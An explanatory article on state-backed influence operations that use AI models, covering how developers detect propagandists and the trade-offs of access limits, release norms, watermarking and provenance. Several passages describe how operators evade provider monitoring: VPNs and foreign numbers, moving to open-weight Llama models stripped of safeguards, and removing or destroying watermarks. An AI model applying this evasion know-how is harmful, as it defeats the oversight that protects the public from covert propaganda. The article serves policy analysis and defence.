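An operator who uses ChatGPT or Claude gives the developer a record of the work, sometimes before anything has gone online. A social media company normally sees a campaign only once the posts are circulating. The operators of the three Iranian state-aligned operations that Anthropic found used VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and foreign phone numbers to get access to Claude, but then named their institutions and roles in conversation with it. Linvill said the Russians behind Dark Clark had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

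Investigators usually begin with a tip or with automated systems that flag suspicious use. They then search the public internet for what the model wrote. Anthropic found a post on the X account of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly, and it connected LKM's sites by their shared hosting. OpenAI began with a set of AI-written social media posts and uncovered the whole Burke Institute. Nimmo and a colleague said at an OpenAI event that the company's investigators now use AI agents to look for suspicious patterns.

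*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* had argued that developers and platforms need each other to detect model-written propaganda. A platform can see a suspicious post but will struggle to tell whether a model wrote it, while the developer can check. So one of the report's fourteen countermeasures was for AI providers to keep their models' outputs and exchange leads with platforms. The report assessed each countermeasure on technical feasibility, social feasibility, the risk of harmful side effects, and impact.

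The cases since then suggest that detection is technically manageable, at least when operators post what the model wrote without much editing. Cooperation depends on companies that compete and have no obligation to help each other. Detection also reduces privacy, because a provider has to store and sometimes inspect what its ordinary users write. It only works on the provider's own customers, since a propagandist who runs an open-weight model leaves the provider no such record.

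Developers exchange leads. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's published work let OpenAI link an operation Anthropic had exposed to "A2Z", an OpenAI case from the year before. Anthropic also sends other companies the web domains and account names it finds. There is much less evidence of platforms sending leads back. Of Anthropic's nine cases, seven came from its own investigations, one from OpenAI's tip and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

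Platforms also respond differently to reports of fake accounts. After researchers reported accounts belonging to Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, Bluesky suspended 65% of them and X took "minimal action", according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

Several of the bodies that used to connect these companies have shrunk. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with the private sector. The Stanford Internet Observatory began to wind down in 2024. University teams such as Clemson's, companies such as Graphika, and journalists still investigate independently, but they can rarely see what an operator typed into a model.

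So most of the evidence now comes from companies that see only their own users and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The low ratings also don't show that AI propaganda is harmless, because developers may have banned some operators before their campaigns could find an audience.

One case suggests how much developers may be missing. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which is how OpenAI learned more about the work. The reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. As OpenAI described them, they also pointed to a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts,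 and AI models running on the operators' own systems.

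## Could limits on access, rules for release or other measures stop them?

An AI-assisted influence operation needs a model that can write convincingly, reliable access to that model, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text can sway. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* the authors turned these needs into four stages at which somebody could step in: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. They then applied four tests to each of their fourteen countermeasures:

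- *Technical feasibility*: can anyone build it, leaving politics aside?
- *Social feasibility*: can one organisation act alone, does it have a reason to, and does existing law allow it?
- *Downside risk*: what harm might it do, such as censorship or bias against some languages or views?
- *Impact*: how much would it reduce the threat?

A measure can easily be feasible without being effective, or the reverse. Anyone can warn the public about AI-written text, but that won't achieve much. Removing all such text from the internet would end the problem, but is impossible.

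| Stage | Measure | Main promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model construction | Developers make outputs detectable | Campaigns become easy to discover | Technically hard, and developers must coordinate |
| | Developers make models more factual | Models spread fewer falsehoods | Affects only some operations |
| | Developers spread "radioactive" data, which leaves traces in models trained on it | AI text becomes easier to detect | May not work, or may be easy to evade |
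| | Governments restrict the collection of training data | Fewer new models where developers comply | Needs strong political will |
| | Governments control AI chips | Prevents some future models | Raises international tension and hurts legitimate business |
| Model access | AI providers restrict use more tightly | Propagandists struggle to get the best models | Providers must coordinate, and legitimate users may suffer |
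| | AI providers adopt norms for release | Limits access to future models | Leaves public models untouched and may concentrate power |
| | AI providers fix security weaknesses | Prevents theft and tampering | Closes only one route to a model |
| Content dissemination | Platforms and AI providers identify AI content together | More campaigns come to light | Misses uncooperative platforms and perhaps encrypted channels |
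| | Platforms require proof of personhood | Operations cost more | Determined operators can cheat |
| | Bodies that take public comments protect themselves | Consultations become harder to flood | May discourage real people |
| | Digital provenance standards spread | AI content becomes easier to detect | Needs coordination on a huge scale |
| Belief formation | Institutions teach media literacy | Operations have less effect | May reduce trust in genuine content |
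| | Developers offer AI tools to readers | People find better information | Tools may be biased, and users may over-rely on them |

The authors noted that the most reliable measure would be not to build large language models at all, but they thought this extremely unlikely.

### Limits on access

The authors describe five ways for a developer to limit who uses a model through its API, and for what:

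1. *Declared purposes.* Users explain what they want the model for and lose access if they do something very different. OpenAI began this way with GPT-3 but switched to a faster, more automated sign-up about eighteen months later.
2. *Limits on apps.* Customers may not build chatbots or other products that let other people type whatever they like into the model.
3. *Trusted institutions only.* The developer admits known companies and research organisations. Huawei seems to have planned this for its model PanGu-α.
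4. *Volume limits.* The developer caps how much each user can generate, or reviews unusually heavy users.
5. *Input filters.* The developer blocks certain requests. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 tried to screen out requests for violent, adult or political pictures. Filters like this need constant updating as new controversies arise.

Propagandists could get past several of these measures. A limit on how much text a user can generate would barely have affected the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines, who placed about 100 articles in fifteen months. An advertising agency such as LKM could pass for a trusted customer with an ordinary purpose.

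Providers also face a collective action problem. Strict checks cost money and put off paying customers, so each gains by being a little laxer than its rivals, and a propagandist needs only one lax provider. The authors thought industry norms or regulation might solve this. In June 2022 OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21, published joint guidelines on access to language models, but it was too early to tell whether other companies would follow the guidelines.

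Even if every provider cooperated, propagandists could still use open-weight models. The authors thought access limits could deny propagandists some financial benefit as long as the best restricted model remained much better than the best open one.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Musser estimated that benefit in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The study extends the 2023 report's cost formula, in which *w* is the hourly wage, *Lᵣ* the number of outputs reviewed per hour, *c* the cost of each output and *p* the share of outputs that are usable. It adds *d*, the chance that the provider catches the user at any one output, and *F*, the cost of starting again after a ban, for instance by opening a new account.

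With a restricted model, whose usable share is *p₁*, each usable post costs (*w*/*Lᵣ* + *c* + *dF*)/*p₁*. With an unmonitored open-weight model, whose usable share is *p₂*, it costs (*w*/*Lᵣ* + *c*)/*p₂*. The restricted model is therefore cheaper as long as

*dF* < (*w*/*Lᵣ* + *c*)(*p₁*/*p₂* − 1)

The last bracket is the restricted model's advantage. Suppose 90% of its outputs are usable, compared with 81% of the open model's, which makes the advantage 11%. Once the expected cost of getting caught exceeds 11% of the cost of generating and reviewing an output, the propagandist saves money by switching to the open model. So even perfect monitoring can't raise the cost of writing the campaign by more than 11%.

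Musser had little data to work with. The wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) came from press reports about Russian troll farms. The assumption that people review text two to ten times as fast as they write it came from studies of programmers. Musser also assumed that a ban takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, then drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges.

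On average, AI became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its outputs were usable. At 75%, it saved about $3 million over a campaign of ten million tweets, although the 95% range ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. If human writers are the only alternative, a provider with about a 4% chance of catching the propagandist at each output can eliminate that saving. If an open-weight model 90% as reliable as the restricted one is available, the propagandist switches to it when that chance reaches about 0.2%, and monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of the campaign.

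Elsewhere in the study, Musser gives a much higher maximum of $740,000 for a case in which the two models are closer, with 75% and 70% of their outputs usable. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives about $100,000 with the study's average values.

The 2023 report cites an unpublished version of this study in a footnote, as quantitative evidence that restrictions can impose "non-negligible costs" on propagandists even when good public models exist. $250,000 is a non-negligible cost, but Musser's own summary describes the effect as "sharply limited" when there are open alternatives. The footnote makes the case for restrictions sound stronger than the study does.

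But the calculation assumes that propagandists weigh their costs carefully, and many don't. Musser pointed out that networks of Twitter accounts had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody checked the output. The operators OpenAI caught in October 2026 were still using ChatGPT when they could have run an open-weight model unobserved. Monitoring seems more useful for catching careless propagandists than for making the work too expensive for careful ones.

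The study also suggests that states have little reason to train their own propaganda models. If a propagandist can fine-tune an open model for $600, spending $4.6 million to train a better one pays off only after about 410 million outputs. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and no official would recover the cost alone.

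### Rules for release

A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The authors therefore considered, as a separate countermeasure, norms about when to release a model.

AI researchers traditionally shared their work, which helped the field advance quickly. OpenAI broke with this custom twice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but delayed the full release, saying that people needed time to study the model and discuss its effects on society. A year later it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access through an API.

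Both decisions drew serious criticism. One blog post about GPT-2 had the headline "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Withholding a model makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to withhold GPT-3. By 2022, though, selling API access had become fairly common among leading developers. Developers also faced political pressure to be more cautious. That September, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address "unsafe releases" of image generators that had no content restrictions.

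The report lists several possible norms for release but does not say which are best. In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version first and watches for misuse before publishing a stronger one. Developers could also formally assess a model's risks before making it public, submit research for safety review before publication, and give outsiders a way to report misuse. These steps need no new technology, but they might need a new institution to set and maintain the rules, and open-source developers could ignore them.

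The main objection to restricting models is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies hold the best models, they decide who may use them and at what price, and they learn things about the technology that nobody else can. The authors acknowledged this danger for both access limits and release norms. It is a reason not to let OpenAI and other companies that would profit from the rules write them.

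A general norm against open release did not take hold. In August 2025, OpenAI itself released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Epoch AI lists as having no restrictions on use. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), within six weeks in mid-2026 a major US lab returned to open weights, and the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

### How much of a lead is left

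Open-weight models are now only months behind the best restricted ones. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, Raschka put it 64 days behind the best public restricted models. The true gap may be larger, since companies may have had stronger models internally before releasing them. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi in early December. An American agreement to stop releasing open-weight models would therefore leave the strongest one, Kimi, available.

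The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general average of four months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity.

Open models' lag of a few months behind restricted ones probably matters very little for propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation made a model only 1.59 points more persuasive on their 100-point scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. Musser's formula measures a model's quality by the share of its outputs a propagandist can use, and for short posts that share is probably almost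 equal for the best open and restricted models. If it were 98% for the restricted model and 97% for the open one, monitoring the restricted model could add only about 1% to the cost of writing, because propagandists could switch to the open one.

At least one major propagandist seems to have switched from a restricted model to open-weight ones. The Next Web (2024) reported that analysts at the security company Recorded Future believed CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was using OpenAI's technology. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified two versions of Meta's Llama 3, modified to remove their safeguards, that the network was likely running on its own servers. Russian military intelligence had reportedly helped pay for the equipment. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and mid-September 2025. The models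 had only 8 billion parameters each, so the network evidently did not need the best open-weight model, let alone the best restricted one.

This leaves both measures much weaker than they looked in 2023. Access limits still give providers a chance to catch propagandists among their own users, but they no longer keep good writing tools away from anyone willing to set up a server. Release norms can't affect the models that propagandists have already downloaded, but they could still hold back future ones, which might matter if those turn out to be much better at long, persuasive conversations.

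### Changing what models write

If access limits can't keep models away from propagandists, developers might at least make the text recognisable. This has worked better for images. Researchers at Meta made tiny changes to training images, a method they called "radioactive data", and could then recognise pictures from a model trained on them, even when only 1% of the training data carried the changes. Text is harder to mark because a short post has only a few dozen words, and changing even one may change the meaning, whereas software can alter many of a photograph's millions of pixels without anyone noticing. According to the report, a pattern clear enough to identify a single post might also be clear enough for the operator to find and remove, so it would be more realistic to trace a large collection of posts to a model.

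A language model usually has several acceptable choices for the next word, and a developer can add a statistical watermark by using a secret key to favour some of them. Anyone with the key can then check whether a long passage contains more of the favoured choices than chance would produce. Google has used such a watermark in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the watermark, and Musser noted that users could remove existing watermarks or destroy them by fine-tuning the model. Researchers were trying to develop watermarks that would survive fine-tuning. If these worked, developers could build them into open-weight models before release, which would help against the propagandists who escape monitoring.

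Provenance standards record where content came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology companies and publishers, has proposed a standard that attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file, including when someone created it and how they edited it. This suits photographs, which usually travel as files, but anyone can copy text out of a file and paste it elsewhere without its history. Tracking raw text across the web might require changes to HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, and attaching authors' names would threaten anonymous speech.

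The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some labelling. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties may help readers of honest publishers, but a covert operator has little reason to obey them. Labels can also affect trust in odd ways. In a study of Airbnb hosts that the 2023 report cites, people trusted profiles less when they believed AI had written them, but only after learning that some profiles were written by humans and others by AI.

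Developers could also train models to be more factual. This would reduce accidental falsehoods, but a propagandist could still mislead people with true statements, selective context and a fake author. The authors warned that a more truthful model might even be more persuasive. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues only partly support that concern. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the count included false claims.

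### Checks on accounts, data and chips

A platform can ask for proof of personhood, meaning evidence that a human is behind an account. It might require a live video at sign-up, or a test when an account posts unusually often. These checks are most useful against automated accounts. An operator could have a model post harmless remarks every few hours and log in only to add the political ones. But the Internet Research Agency could hire people to pass the tests, and an account that passes may look more trustworthy. The checks also threaten people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they don't cover email or websites. They would have done little against the false journalists of Bogus Bylines, who reached readers through real editors.

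Government agencies that invite public comments have a similar problem. A US audit found that, at some agencies, up to 30% of the people whose email addresses were attached to comments said they had not written them. Agencies could verify identities, but each extra step may discourage real citizens from commenting. An advisory body on federal procedure has chosen not to propose sweeping changes, partly because AI could also help people take part.

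Governments could instead try to prevent developers from building new models. Privacy laws that make it harder to collect text from the web would slow some developers, but they would also affect other industries and could hinder researchers who study propaganda. The laws would have little effect unless they covered developers everywhere.

Chip controls are easier to impose because a few companies dominate the supply chain. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The report said this might slow Chinese development of language models. It may have done so, but a Chinese company makes the leading open-weight model of late 2026. Chip controls also don't affect existing models. The report pointed out that governments, often the most effective propagandists, are best able to get around the controls.

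### Helping the audience

The last two measures aim to reduce demand for propaganda, while the earlier ones aim to reduce its supply. There is some evidence that media literacy lessons help people tell real news from fake news. Older lessons often taught people to spot trolls by their repetitive posts or lack of personal detail, but a language model can easily avoid both. Teachers can still show people how to check a claim and recognise a slanted article, whoever wrote it. Telling them that any account might be a bot is riskier, because it gives them an excuse to dismiss anyone they disagree with.

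AI tools could do some of the checking for readers. The report suggests browser extensions that flag suspicious accounts, and models that point out flaws in an argument or find other sources on the same subject. Some of this now exists in ordinary chatbots, which can search the web and cite what they find. But the tools have biases, and social media companies may not let outside developers connect such tools to their platforms. Readers may also choose tools that confirm what they already believe, and the people who most want slanted material are probably the least likely to install a tool that points out its flaws.
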